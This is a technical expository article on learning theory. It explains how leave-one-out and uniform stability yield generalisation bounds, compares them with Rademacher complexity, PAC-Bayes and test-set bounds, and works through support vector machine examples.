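# Leave-one-out stability as a source of generalisation guarantees, compared with Rademacher complexity and PAC-Bayes

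## What a generalisation guarantee says and why training error is not enough

In statistical learning theory, a generalisation guarantee is a bound on how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. Algorithmic stability derives such bounds from how little the model changes when one training example is removed or replaced. The two main alternatives are Rademacher complexity, which measures the richness of the set of models available to training, and PAC-Bayes (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which measures how far training moves a distribution over models from one fixed beforehand.

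### The setting

An example z usually consists of an input and its correct label, such as a photograph and the name of the animal in it. Examples come independently from a single unknown probability distribution D. A learning algorithm A takes a training set S of n examples and returns a model A(S). A loss function ℓ(f, z) scores a model f on an example z with a number between 0 and L. In classification, the usual loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so L = 1 and the average loss is the error rate.

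The population risk R(f) is the expected loss of f on a fresh example from D. The training error is the average loss on the examples in S:

R_S(f) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f, z₁) + … + ℓ(f, zₙ)]

The generalisation gap of the trained model is R(A(S)) − R_S(A(S)), its population risk minus its training error. We can compute the training error from the training set, but the population risk depends on the unknown D, so a guarantee bounds the gap from above and adds that bound to the training error. Because a sample can be unrepresentative by chance, most guarantees hold only with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S, where δ is the failure probability. Some authors, including Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues (2018) in *Generalization Error in Deep Learning*, call the absolute value of the gap the generalisation error. Keeping the sign is useful because a positive gap means that the training error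 underestimates the population risk.

A model can have a small gap between its error on training data and its error on fresh data and still be inaccurate. A classifier that labels every photograph "cat" will have nearly the same error rate on old and new photographs, but that rate may be high. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) make a related criticism of classical theory in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They argue that a small class of models protects against overfitting, which is a large gap, but may contain no model that fits the data.

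### A model fixed in advance

Suppose someone chooses f before seeing any data. The losses ℓ(f, z₁), …, ℓ(f, zₙ) are then independent numbers between 0 and L, each with expectation R(f), and the training error is their average. An inequality from Hoeffding's *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables* (1963, reprinted 1994) limits the chance that this average falls short of R(f) by ε or more:

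P( R(f) − R_S(f) ≥ ε ) ≤ exp(−2nε²/L²)

The proof starts with Markov's inequality, which for any s > 0 bounds the probability on the left by exp(−sε) times the expectation of exp(s(R(f) − R_S(f))). Because the model f is fixed and the examples are independent, this expectation is a product of n factors, one for each example. Each loss has mean R(f) and lies in an interval of length L, so each factor is at most exp(s²L²/(8n²)). The product is therefore at most exp(s²L²/(8n)), and setting s = 4nε/L² gives the result.

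Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives a guarantee in its usual form. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f) ≤ R_S(f) + L · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

For an error rate (L = 1) with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 0.012. A model that errs on 3 per cent of the sample therefore has a population risk of at most 4.2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A two-sided interval uses ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), which raises the term to 0.0136. The term does not depend on the model, so it is the same for a two-line rule and a network with a billion parameters, provided that both were chosen without using the sample.

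### What changes when the data choose the model

The proof's first step fails for A(S) because A(S) depends on all n examples. Its losses on them are no longer independent, and their expectation is no longer the population risk. *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*, by Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi, gives the extreme case of a function that returns the right label on every training input and the wrong label everywhere else. Its training error is 0 and, if no single input has positive probability, its population risk is 1.

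This does not contradict Hoeffding's inequality. For each function, the allowance fails on a set of samples with probability at most δ, but this set differs from function to function. An algorithm that searches for low training error is therefore partly searching for a function for which the allowance fails on the given sample.

The bound can also fail without a contrived function. Take 100 training examples and a thousand models that label inputs by independent coin flips, so that each has a population risk of one half. At δ = 0.05 the bound allows population risk to exceed training error by 0.122, so a model breaks it by making 37 errors or fewer. Each model has about a 0.6 per cent chance of doing so, but the chance that at least one of the thousand does is above 99 per cent. If any model does, an algorithm that picks the lowest training error will return one that breaks the bound.

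With finitely many models the repair is easy. If there are N of them, their failure probabilities add up to at most N times the failure probability of one, and solving for ε again gives an allowance of

L · √( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

which holds for all N models together and therefore for whichever one the algorithm picks. For the coin-flippers it comes to 0.22, which is wide but honest. The price grows only with the logarithm of N: with 10,000 examples, a search through a million models raises the allowance from 0.012 to 0.029.

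N has to be the number of models that were available before the data arrived. In an example from Ebtekar and colleagues, an unknown function on the integers 0 to 18 takes the values 4, 8 and 11 at the points 4, 8 and 11. The cubic x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), in arithmetic modulo 19, fits all three observations and predicts 9 at the point 0. It belongs to the class of all 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. It also belongs to the class of cubics that share its leading terms, which has only 361 members, the same number as the class of straight lines. But anyone who uses N = 361 for those cubics has used the data to build the class, so the formula no longer applies.

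### Three repairs

Counting models does not work when their parameters are real-valued, because there are infinitely many possible models. The approaches compared in the following sections each replace ln N with another quantity.

Rademacher complexity also relies on uniform convergence, which means bounding the generalisation gap of every model in the class at once. It measures how well the models can correlate with random plus and minus signs on the sample, rather than how many models there are. A group of models that behave alike on the sample therefore loosens the bound no more than one of them would.

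In PAC-Bayes, the analyst fixes a distribution over models, the prior, without using the sample, and chooses another, the posterior, after seeing it. The bound applies to the average risk under the posterior and grows with the KL divergence between the two distributions, which measures in nats how far the posterior has moved from the prior. If the posterior stays close to the prior, the divergence adds little to the bound, even when the model class is very large.

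Stability limits the influence of each example on the trained model, without reference to the hypothesis class. If an example hardly affects the model, the model's loss on that example is close to what it would have been if the example were new. The memorising function above fails this requirement as badly as possible, because removing an example from its training set raises its loss on that example from 0 to 1.

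The literature is not consistent about letters. From here on they have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | number of training examples |
| δ | failure probability of a guarantee |
| L | upper end of the loss range, [0, L] |
| β | uniform stability under removal: the largest change in loss at any test point, over all datasets, when one training example is removed |
| γ | uniform stability under replacement: the same quantity when another example takes the place of the one removed |
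| ρ | margin: how far a classifier's score for the correct label exceeds its highest score for any other |
| G | Lipschitz constant: a function's output moves at most G times as far as its input |

Replacing a training example means removing one and adding another. Each step changes the loss by at most β, so γ is at most 2β.

### Vacuous bounds and perfect fits

A correct bound can still be useless. It is vacuous if it is no better than what random guessing would guarantee, which for ten equally common classes is an error rate of 0.9. Bounds based on counting models can easily be vacuous. A network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, is one of 2 to the power of 32 million possible networks, so ln N is about 22 million. With 10,000 examples the allowance is 33, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning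 theory, works through the classical bounds that count only the distinct ways in which a class can label a sample. For neural networks, these bounds are also vacuous once the parameters substantially outnumber the examples.

Modern networks are usually overparameterised, meaning they have enough capacity to fit the training set in many different ways, including with wrong labels. Many also interpolate, meaning they reach zero training error. An interpolating model's population risk equals its generalisation gap, and its training error cannot distinguish it from a function that memorises the training set, which also has zero training error. Classical reasoning predicts that networks with far more parameters than examples will overfit badly, but Jakubovitz and colleagues note that in practice they do not. This mismatch is why the choice between the three approaches matters most for neural networks.

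### Guarantees on average and guarantees with high probability

Some results bound the gap only in expectation, averaged over all the training sets that D might have produced. Others bound it with high probability, on all but a fraction δ of those training sets. The difference matters in practice because whoever trains a model has only one training set. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) prefers high-probability guarantees because they apply, at a stated confidence, to the training set actually observed.

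An algorithm might have a gap of 0.5 on one training set in fifty and no gap on the rest. Its expected gap would be only 0.01, but a bound that holds with probability 0.99 must be at least 0.5, because the bad training sets occur 2 per cent of the time.

Markov's inequality converts a bound in expectation into a high-probability bound, but the result is weak when the failure probability is small. If a gap is never negative and averages 0.01, it exceeds 0.2 with probability at most 0.05. For a failure probability of one in a million, the same conversion gives a bound of 10,000, which is uninformative. Hoeffding's allowance for a fixed model with 10,000 examples rises only from 0.012 to 0.026 for the same change in failure probability. Real gaps can also be negative, so a small average may result from large positive and negative gaps cancelling. Stability arguments give bounds in expectation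 with little extra work, and much of the research on them has sought high-probability bounds that grow more slowly than Markov's as the failure probability shrinks.

### What a held-out test set already provides

A much simpler way around this difficulty is to keep some examples out of training. The trained model does not depend on them, so with respect to those examples it is fixed in advance, and Hoeffding's inequality applies with the number of test examples m in place of n. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

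*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) bounds error rates more tightly than Hoeffding's inequality by using the fact that the number of errors on m test examples follows a binomial distribution. Given k observed errors, the bound is the largest true error rate at which k or fewer errors would have probability at least δ. For 38 errors in 100 examples, Hoeffding's bound gives a 90 per cent interval from 0.26 to 0.50, and the exact calculation narrows it to 0.30 to 0.47. The gain is far larger when the observed error rate is near zero. For a model with no errors on 10,000 test examples, the exact bound is at most ln(1/δ)/m, or about 0.0003 at δ = 0.05, compared with 0.012 from Hoeffding's bound.

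A test-set bound is the baseline for any other guarantee, and it is usually numerically tighter. In *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) re-examined fourteen published PAC-Bayes certificates for neural networks and found that a plain test-set bound gave a better guarantee in thirteen cases.

Data held back for a test set can't be used for training, which is a problem when data are scarce. Picard-Weibel and colleagues put the usual share held back at 10 to 35 per cent. In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) studied synthetic classification tasks with roughly 30 to 60 data points, where a bound that uses every point for training should do well. Their PAC-Bayes bounds could compete with a commonly used test-set bound, but the exact binomial test-set bound was still tighter.

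A test set also becomes less reliable once developers adjust a model in response to its test score, because the test data, like the training data, have then helped to choose the model. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined over one hundred Kaggle competitions in which many contestants had repeatedly scored their models against the same held-out data, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This finding is reassuring about common practice, but it does not prove that reusing a test set is safe in general.

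Anyone who wants a guarantee for one finished model, and has data to spare, should use a test set. A bound based on the training data is meant to let every example be used for training and to relate the generalisation gap to features of the method, such as the strength of a penalty on large weights or the number of training steps. A test score measures how well a model generalises but doesn't explain why, or predict what would happen with twice the data or a different algorithm.

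### The same-distribution assumption

In their standard forms, guarantees from stability, Rademacher complexity and PAC-Bayes all rely on the assumption that the training examples are drawn independently from the same distribution D as new data. Evaluation on a test set also relies on independent draws from D. Langford calls this the "only unverifiable assumption" in the framework and gives the example of weather forecasting, where it is not quite true but seems a reasonable approximation for days that are far apart.

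The assumption that new data come from D often fails in deployment. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner, or users may start asking about things that did not exist when the training data were collected. Zhao lists distribution shift and adversarial inputs among the problems that classical generalisation bounds do not address. Let τ be the total variation distance between D and the new distribution, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any one event. A model's expected loss can rise by as much as L · τ when it moves from D to the new distribution, and a sample from D alone contains no information about τ.

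## How leave-one-out stability yields a guarantee

### Nearest neighbours

The k-nearest-neighbour rule labels a new input by a majority vote among the k training examples whose inputs lie closest to it. With k = 1 it can reproduce any labelling of any finite set of distinct inputs. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of models is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, so the VC dimension of this rule's class is infinite. The classical bounds for infinite classes replace ln N with a term that grows with the VC dimension, so they give no guarantee for this rule.

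Rogers and Wagner (1978), in *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules*, got round the problem by looking at how the rule uses its data and ignoring the size of its class. They studied the leave-one-out error, which they called the deleted estimate. Write S∖i for the training set without its i-th example. The leave-one-out error is then

R_loo(S) = (1/n) · [ℓ(A(S∖1), z₁) + … + ℓ(A(S∖n), zₙ)]

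The leave-one-out estimate averages the error on each example of a model trained on the others. Rogers and Wagner proved that for any rule whose prediction depends only on the k nearest examples, the mean-square difference between this estimate and the population risk is at most a constant divided by n, the number of examples. The constant depends on k and the number of possible labels, and the bound holds for every distribution.

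A lemma in a follow-up by Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Performance Bounds for Potential Function Rules*, makes the reason plain. For any classification rule that ignores the order of its examples, and with the error rate as the risk,

E[(R_loo(S) − R(A(S)))²] ≤ 1/(2n) + 3 · P(removing one example changes the label of a fresh input)

For k-nearest neighbours, removing an example can change the prediction on a fresh input only if that example was among the k closest to it. All n examples are equally likely to be among them, so the probability of a change is at most k/n and the right-hand side of the bound is at most (1 + 6k)/(2n). With k = 5 and n = 10,000 this is 0.00155, which corresponds to a typical discrepancy of about 0.04 between the leave-one-out error and the true error. The bound does not depend on the number of models or the dimension of the inputs.

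Chebyshev's inequality turns such a result into a statement about a single training set, because the chance of a deviation of ε or more is at most the mean squared deviation divided by ε². This bound requires 31,000 examples for 95 per cent confidence that the five-nearest-neighbour estimate is within 0.1 of the truth. In the same year, *Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates* (Devroye and Wagner, 1979) gave the first bounds for these rules whose failure probability falls exponentially with n. The constants in the exponential bound are so large that, for inputs in the plane, the same guarantee requires about 21 million examples. The exponential bound is tighter than Chebyshev's only for very large samples or very small failure probabilities.

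### Four kinds of stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) extended the idea in *Stability and Generalization* to any bounded loss and to algorithms that are not local. They wanted to bound the generalisation gap of the one model an algorithm returns, in cases where it may be impossible to describe the class it searches, let alone measure it. They assumed that the algorithm is deterministic and that the order of the examples does not matter. *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms* (Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil, 2005) later dropped both assumptions.

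The definitions differ in where they measure the effect of removing an example and whether they average that effect or take the worst case. In each, i can be any position in the training set.

- An algorithm has hypothesis stability β₁ if the loss on a fresh example z changes by at most β₁ on average: E |ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S∖i), z)| ≤ β₁, where the expectation is over both S and z.
- It has pointwise hypothesis stability β₂ if the loss on the removed example itself changes by at most β₂ on average: E |ℓ(A(S), zᵢ) − ℓ(A(S∖i), zᵢ)| ≤ β₂.
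- It has error stability at a given level if the population risk changes by at most that much, |R(A(S)) − R(A(S∖i))|, for every training set S.
- It has uniform stability β if |ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S∖i), z)| ≤ β for every training set S and every test point z, however improbable.

Uniform stability implies the other three with the same bound, since a worst case is never smaller than an average. Bousquet and Elisseeff also state that hypothesis stability implies error stability. Strictly, this holds only on average over training sets, because they require error stability to hold for every training set S, while hypothesis stability gives no bound for any particular one.

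Hypothesis stability does not imply pointwise hypothesis stability. The memorising function, which is right only on its training inputs, is a counterexample. If no single input has positive probability, removing an example does not change the loss at a fresh input, so the hypothesis stability coefficient β₁ is 0. The loss at the removed input rises from 0 to 1, so the pointwise coefficient β₂ is 1.

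The same function shows that error stability alone does not guarantee generalisation. Its population risk is 1 whatever the training set, so its error stability is perfect, yet its generalisation gap is as large as possible. Kutin and Niyogi (2002) give a less contrived example in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error*. Their rule copies the label of the nearest training input if that input lies within a tiny distance, and otherwise answers 1. If the distance shrinks faster than 1/n, the error-stability parameter goes to zero while the gap approaches the error rate of always answering 1. Kearns and Ron (1999) introduced error stability in *Algorithmic Stability and Sanity-Check Bounds for Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation* for a more modest purpose, to bound the error of the leave-one-out estimate. They showed that, for algorithms that minimise training error, such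 bounds must still depend on the VC dimension in the worst case.

### The expected gap is the effect of one swap

The first step towards a guarantee is an exact identity, and it needs no stability at all. Let z′ be a fresh example from D, and write Sⁱ for the training set in which z′ has taken the place of zᵢ. Then for any symmetric algorithm

E[R(A(S)) − R_S(A(S))] = E[ℓ(A(S), z′) − ℓ(A(Sⁱ), z′)]

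The proof consists of renaming variables. The expected population risk is E ℓ(A(S), z′), because z′ is a fresh example. The expected training error is E ℓ(A(S), zᵢ) for any i, because by symmetry all n training losses have the same expectation. Since zᵢ and z′ are drawn independently from the same distribution, we can swap their names without changing the expectation, so E ℓ(A(S), zᵢ) = E ℓ(A(Sⁱ), z′).

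Both terms on the right are losses at the same point z′, which is outside the training set in the first term and inside it in the second. The average gap is therefore exactly the average amount by which training on an example lowers the model's loss on it. For the memorising function, the loss is 1 when z′ is outside the training set and 0 when it is inside, which gives the gap of 1 already computed directly.

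Stability bounds the right-hand side. With uniform stability, the swap changes the loss by at most γ, so the expected gap is at most γ and hence at most 2β. The averaged notions bound the two steps of the swap separately. Removing zᵢ changes the loss at a fresh point by at most β₁ on average, and adding z′ changes the loss at z′ itself by at most β₂ on average. The expected gap is therefore at most β₁ + β₂.

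### Why leave-one-out error is almost unbiased

The same renaming shows how the leave-one-out error behaves. In each of its n terms the tested example is fresh with respect to the model that faces it, so

E[R_loo(S)] = E[R(A(S∖i))]

The leave-one-out error is thus an unbiased estimate of the risk of a model trained on n − 1 examples. As an estimate for the model trained on all n, its bias is E[ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S∖i), z)], where z is a fresh example, and hypothesis stability bounds this by β₁. The bound needs no condition on the loss at training points, which may be much lower than at fresh ones.

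An unbiased estimate can still be wildly wrong on the training set at hand. Devroye and Wagner's paper on potential functions has a striking case. Suppose that labels are fair coin flips with no relation to the inputs, and that the rule predicts whichever label was more common in the training set. Every model has a population risk of one half. If n is even and exactly half the labels are heads, then leaving out a head puts heads in the minority, and the rule predicts tails. The same happens in reverse for a tail. Every leave-one-out prediction is wrong and R_loo is 1. This happens with probability 0.08 when n = 100 and still 0.008 when n = 10,000, since the probability falls only as 1/√n. (The training error on those same unlucky samples is exactly one half, which is correct.)

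### From the average to a single training set

A bound on the expected gap leaves open how far the gap strays from its mean. The simplest remedy is to bound its mean square, as Devroye and Wagner had done for classification, and then to apply Chebyshev's inequality. For a loss between 0 and L, Bousquet and Elisseeff's generalisation of the lemma is

E[(R(A(S)) − R_loo(S))²] ≤ L²/(2n) + 3Lβ₁

The proof starts by expanding the square. The leave-one-out error is an average of n losses, so its square contains n² products. The n products of a loss with itself account for the term L²/(2n), which is of the size one would expect for an average of n independent numbers. The rest of the expansion involves two different examples at a time, and suitable renaming rearranges it into three products. In each of these, one factor is the change in loss at a fresh point when one example is removed from the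 training set. The other factor lies between −L and L, so each product contributes at most Lβ₁.

For the training error the algebra is identical except that the decisive factor is now the change in loss at zᵢ when z′ replaces it. Removing zᵢ costs β₂. Adding z′ afterwards costs only β₁, since zᵢ is by then a fresh point for both models. Hence

E[(R(A(S)) − R_S(A(S)))²] ≤ L²/(2n) + 3L(β₁ + β₂)

Chebyshev's inequality converts the two lines into guarantees, each of which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

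R(A(S)) ≤ R_loo(S) + √( (L² + 6Lnβ₁) / (2nδ) )

R(A(S)) ≤ R_S(A(S)) + √( (L² + 6Ln(β₁ + β₂)) / (2nδ) )

The 2002 paper states the second guarantee with 12Lnβ₂ in place of 6Ln(β₁ + β₂). That version is false, as an artificial example shows. Suppose every label is 1, and an algorithm given n examples predicts 1 on the inputs it has seen and 0 elsewhere, but given n − 1 examples predicts 1 everywhere. Removing an example leaves the loss on that example at 0, so β₂ = 0, but the training error is 0 and the population risk is 1. Including β₁ avoids this failure, because β₁ = 1 here. Elisseeff and colleagues instead repaired the theorem by redefining pointwise hypothesis stability to compare training sets of equal size, with one example replaced. They credited Poggio and others with spotting the mistake.

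When β₁ and β₂ shrink in proportion to 1/n, both guarantees tighten as 1/√n, which is as fast as Hoeffding's inequality for a model fixed in advance. Nearest neighbours meets this condition for β₁, since β₁ ≤ k/n. Both guarantees depend poorly on δ, which appears inside the square root without a logarithm. This cannot be improved in general, because hypothesis stability alone cannot give a bound whose failure probability falls exponentially with n. In the coin-flip example, hypothesis stability goes to zero as n grows, but the leave-one-out estimate is still off by one half with probability of order 1/√n.

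### Uniform stability and McDiarmid's inequality

With uniform stability one can do much better, thanks to an inequality that McDiarmid published in 1989. Suppose that a quantity F computed from n independent examples never changes by more than c when one of them is replaced. Then F is unlikely to be far above its mean:

P( F(S) − E[F(S)] ≥ ε ) ≤ exp( −2ε² / (nc²) )

Hoeffding's inequality is the special case in which F is an average of n numbers between 0 and L, and c = L/n. McDiarmid's inequality allows F to depend on the examples in any way, provided that no single example has much influence, which is what stability guarantees.

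Take F to be the generalisation gap, R(A(S)) − R_S(A(S)), and replace one example. The population risk moves by at most 2β. The training error moves for two reasons. The n − 1 examples that stay in place each see their loss change by at most 2β, and the swapped example can change its own loss by up to L, which after division by n adds L/n. Altogether c = 4β + L/n. The renaming identity has already shown that the mean of F is at most 2β. Setting the right-hand side of McDiarmid's inequality equal to δ and solving for ε gives Bousquet and Elisseeff's main theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

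R(A(S)) ≤ R_S(A(S)) + 2β + (4nβ + L) · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

The leave-one-out version comes from the same calculation with R_loo in place of the training error. Its bias is at most β, so

R(A(S)) ≤ R_loo(S) + β + (4nβ + L) · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

(For this second bound β should strictly be the larger of the stabilities at n and at n − 1 examples, since the leave-one-out models have one example fewer. When β is proportional to 1/n the correction is negligible.)

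If β = 0, both lines reduce to Hoeffding's bound, as they should, because an algorithm that no example can influence returns a model fixed in advance. In general, the factor 4nβ accounts for the model's dependence on the data. When β equals a constant divided by n, this factor is constant and the bound shrinks as 1/√n. When β shrinks only as 1/√n, the factor grows as √n, which cancels the 1/√n decrease, so more data never improves the bound. Later proofs considerably relax the requirement that β shrink faster than 1/√n.

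Suppose that L = 1, n = 10,000 and all the stability parameters equal 1/n. At δ = 0.05, the leave-one-out bound from Chebyshev's inequality allows 0.084 and the one from McDiarmid's allows 0.061. At δ = 10⁻⁶, Chebyshev's allows 18.7 and McDiarmid's only 0.13. Small values of δ matter even to people content with 95 per cent confidence because, as Elisseeff and colleagues point out, someone who tries Q algorithms has to divide δ by Q to get a bound that covers all of them. With a hundred algorithms, the allowance from Chebyshev's inequality rises to 0.84, while the one from McDiarmid's stays just below 0.1.

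### Why a penalty on the norm makes learning stable

The theorem requires uniform stability, which is a severe condition because it must hold for every dataset, including ones that D would almost never produce. The most influential part of Bousquet and Elisseeff's paper is the proof that a large and widely used family of algorithms meets this condition.

These algorithms learn a real-valued function f in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. A kernel k(x, x′) measures the similarity between two inputs, and the space it generates has an inner product ⟨·,·⟩ and a norm ‖f‖ that measures roughly how steep or wiggly f is. The space is called "reproducing" because the inner product of f with k(x, ·) gives the value of f at x: f(x) = ⟨f, k(x, ·)⟩. In the simplest case, k(x, x′) is the dot product, f(x) = w · x is a linear function, and ‖f‖ is the length of the weight vector w. With some other kernels,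 such as the Gaussian exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2s²)) with width s, the space has infinitely many dimensions.

The algorithm returns the function f that minimises

J(f) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f, z₁) + … + ℓ(f, zₙ)] + λ‖f‖²

The first part is the training error and the second is a penalty whose strength λ > 0 the user sets. Two constants describe the problem. The number κ satisfies k(x, x) ≤ κ² for every input x, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this implies |f(x)| ≤ κ‖f‖, so that functions close in norm are close at every input. The number σ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the prediction f(x). The loss must also be a convex function of the prediction. Under these conditions

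β ≤ σ²κ² / (2λn)

For the proof, let f minimise J, and let g minimise the objective J∖i, which is J with the loss on zᵢ deleted but with the divisor n kept. The penalty curves upwards equally in every direction, and adding a convex training error cannot flatten it. Moving away from a minimiser therefore raises the objective by at least λ times the squared distance travelled:

J(g) ≥ J(f) + λ‖f − g‖²  and  J∖i(f) ≥ J∖i(g) + λ‖f − g‖²

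Add the two inequalities. Everything that J and J∖i have in common cancels, and only the loss on the deleted example survives:

2λ‖f − g‖² ≤ (1/n) · [ℓ(g, zᵢ) − ℓ(f, zᵢ)]

The bracket is at most σ|g(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ)|, which is at most σκ‖f − g‖. Dividing both sides by 2λ‖f − g‖ gives ‖f − g‖ ≤ σκ/(2λn). Because f and g are close in norm, they are close at every point, and their losses at any test point z differ by at most σκ‖f − g‖ ≤ σ²κ²/(2λn).

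Each example has weight 1/n in the objective, so it contributes a gradient of norm at most σκ/n. The penalty has curvature 2λ, so removing one example moves the solution by at most σκ/(2λn). As λ approaches zero, this bound grows without limit and no longer restricts how far one example can move the solution.

Because J∖i keeps the divisor n, minimising it differs slightly from retraining on n − 1 examples, which would be equivalent to minimising J∖i with the penalty multiplied by (n − 1)/n. The difference does not matter for the training-error bound, because that bound compares only S with Sⁱ, two training sets of the same size, and uses J∖i as an intermediate step between them.

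Neither the number of dimensions nor any property of D appears in the result. For the Gaussian kernel, κ = 1 for all inputs, and the user knows λ before training. Bousquet and Elisseeff contrast this with bounds based on the VC dimension of the set of functions below a given norm. Practitioners fix λ and learn the norm of the solution only after training, so a class-based bound has to hold for all possible norms at once, and it requires a complexity measure for which often only loose estimates exist. The stability bound applies directly to the minimisation carried out in training.

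The slope of the squared loss grows with the size of the error, so no single σ works for all predictions. But the penalty also limits the size of the predictions. The solution cannot have a higher objective than the zero function, so if all target values lie between 0 and B, then λ‖f‖² ≤ B². This keeps the predictions in a bounded range, on which σ is finite.

A similar argument works for algorithms that return a distribution over models instead of a single model. If the algorithm minimises the average training loss plus λ times the KL divergence from a fixed distribution, Bousquet and Elisseeff prove that β ≤ L²/(λn). The fixed distribution serves as a PAC-Bayes prior, and the divergence term limits how much the returned distribution changes when one training example is removed.

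### Classification and the margin loss

Uniform stability does not directly give a useful bound on the error rate. The 0-1 loss is always 0 or 1, so removing a training example changes the loss at a test point by either 0 or 1, and a uniform stability β below 1 must be 0. If β = 0, replacing an example never changes a prediction. Since n replacements can turn any training set into any other, the algorithm then returns the same classifier whatever the data. Every classification algorithm that learns anything therefore has β = 1 with respect to the 0-1 loss, which makes the bound vacuous.

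Kutin and Niyogi give an example that shows how strict this definition is. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the true label switches from −1 to 1 at some threshold. The algorithm puts its own threshold between the last −1 and the first 1 in the sample, at a position that depends on the average of the inputs. Any small change to the data shifts this threshold slightly. Almost every prediction stays the same, but the loss changes by 1 for inputs between the old threshold and the new one. Because the definition uses the worst test point, it doesn't distinguish this small shift from a change in most of the predictions.

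Measuring the score behind the predicted label fixes this problem. Many classifiers, including support vector machines, compute a real number f(x) and predict its sign. With labels y coded as −1 and 1, the margin on an example is y · f(x), which is positive when the prediction is correct and large when the score is also far from zero. For a required margin ρ > 0, the margin loss is 1 if y · f(x) ≤ 0, 0 if y · f(x) ≥ ρ, and decreases linearly from 1 to 0 in between.

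This loss has slope 1/ρ at most. If removing an example changes no score by more than some amount b, the margin loss has uniform stability b/ρ, which can be as small as one likes. The margin loss is also never below the 0-1 loss, so its expectation is at least the error rate. Applying the main theorem to it gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error rate ≤ (average margin loss on S) + 2b/ρ + (4nb/ρ + 1) · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

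A larger ρ makes the stability terms smaller, but more correct predictions near the boundary then count as partial errors. The user has to fix ρ before seeing the data. Bousquet and Elisseeff also prove a version that holds simultaneously for all values of ρ up to some limit. This version multiplies b by e ≈ 2.72 and adds a term that grows extremely slowly as ρ shrinks.

### A support vector machine with 10,000 examples

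The soft-margin support vector machine minimises J with the hinge loss, which is 1 − y · f(x) when that is positive and 0 otherwise. This loss is convex with σ = 1. The proof above shows that removing an example changes every score by at most b = κ²/(2λn). (The analysis leaves out the constant offset that standard support vector machines add to f, and whether it can be included was an open question in 2002.) With a required margin of ρ = 1 the bound becomes

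error rate ≤ (clipped training loss) + κ²/(λn) + (1 + 2κ²/λ) · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

where the clipped training loss is the average hinge loss with each example's contribution cut off at 1.

Let κ = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. The square root in the bound is then 0.0122, which is the allowance for a model chosen before seeing the data. The penalty strength λ determines the factor by which the bound multiplies this allowance.

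| λ | Largest change in any score when one example is removed | Amount added to the clipped training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.037 |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.26 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 2.47 |

At λ = 0.1 the bound multiplies the allowance by 21. If the machine's clipped training loss is 0.05, the bound guarantees an error rate of at most 0.31, which is better than guessing between two labels but much weaker than the guarantee from a test set of the same size. At λ = 0.01 the factor is 201, and the bound is vacuous even for a machine that fits its data perfectly. Reducing the added term to 0.26 at this λ would take about 900,000 examples. With 10,000 examples, the added term alone exceeds one half when λ is below about 0.05.

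In the row for λ = 1, the bound is again vacuous, this time because of its first term, the clipped training loss. The penalty is so strong that the solution's norm cannot exceed κ/(2λ) = 1/2, so every score lies between −1/2 and 1/2. No example can reach the required margin of 1, and the clipped training loss is therefore at least 1/2. A smaller ρ could reduce this loss, but the stability terms scale as 1/ρ and would grow correspondingly.

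For small λ the added term is of order 1/(λ√n), so it goes to zero only if λ stays well above 1/√n as the sample grows. Bousquet and Elisseeff acknowledged that no theory guarantees this for the λ that works best in practice, which presumably depends on the noise in the data. They thought a bound of order 1/√(λn) should be possible and left it as an open problem.

### Algorithms that only minimise training error

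Bousquet and Elisseeff say that their method is not suited to algorithms that simply minimise training error. Their main theorem has almost the same form for training error as for leave-one-out error, so it can be tight only when the two errors are close. An algorithm that only minimises training error will make it much lower than the leave-one-out error. To be stable in their sense, a method must "significantly depart from an empirical risk minimizer" and accept a fair number of training errors, though ideally no more than label noise would explain.

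Kutin and Niyogi show that empirical risk minimisation can fail to be uniformly stable even over a finite set of classifiers. For some training sets, changing a single example switches the output between two classifiers that disagree. The uniform stability constant is then at least the largest difference between their losses, however many examples there are. A bound based on the number of classifiers still gives the algorithm a good guarantee, so an algorithm can generalise well without being uniformly stable.

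One response is to require stability only for most training sets. Kutin and Niyogi's training stability requires that replacing a point have little effect on the loss at that point and on the average loss over the remaining points, with an exponentially small fraction of exceptions. They extended McDiarmid's inequality to allow for these exceptions and obtained a failure probability that still falls exponentially with n. The constants are again large. With L = 1 and a stability of 1/n, their bound requires about 2.5 million examples to guarantee a gap below 0.1 at 95 per cent confidence.

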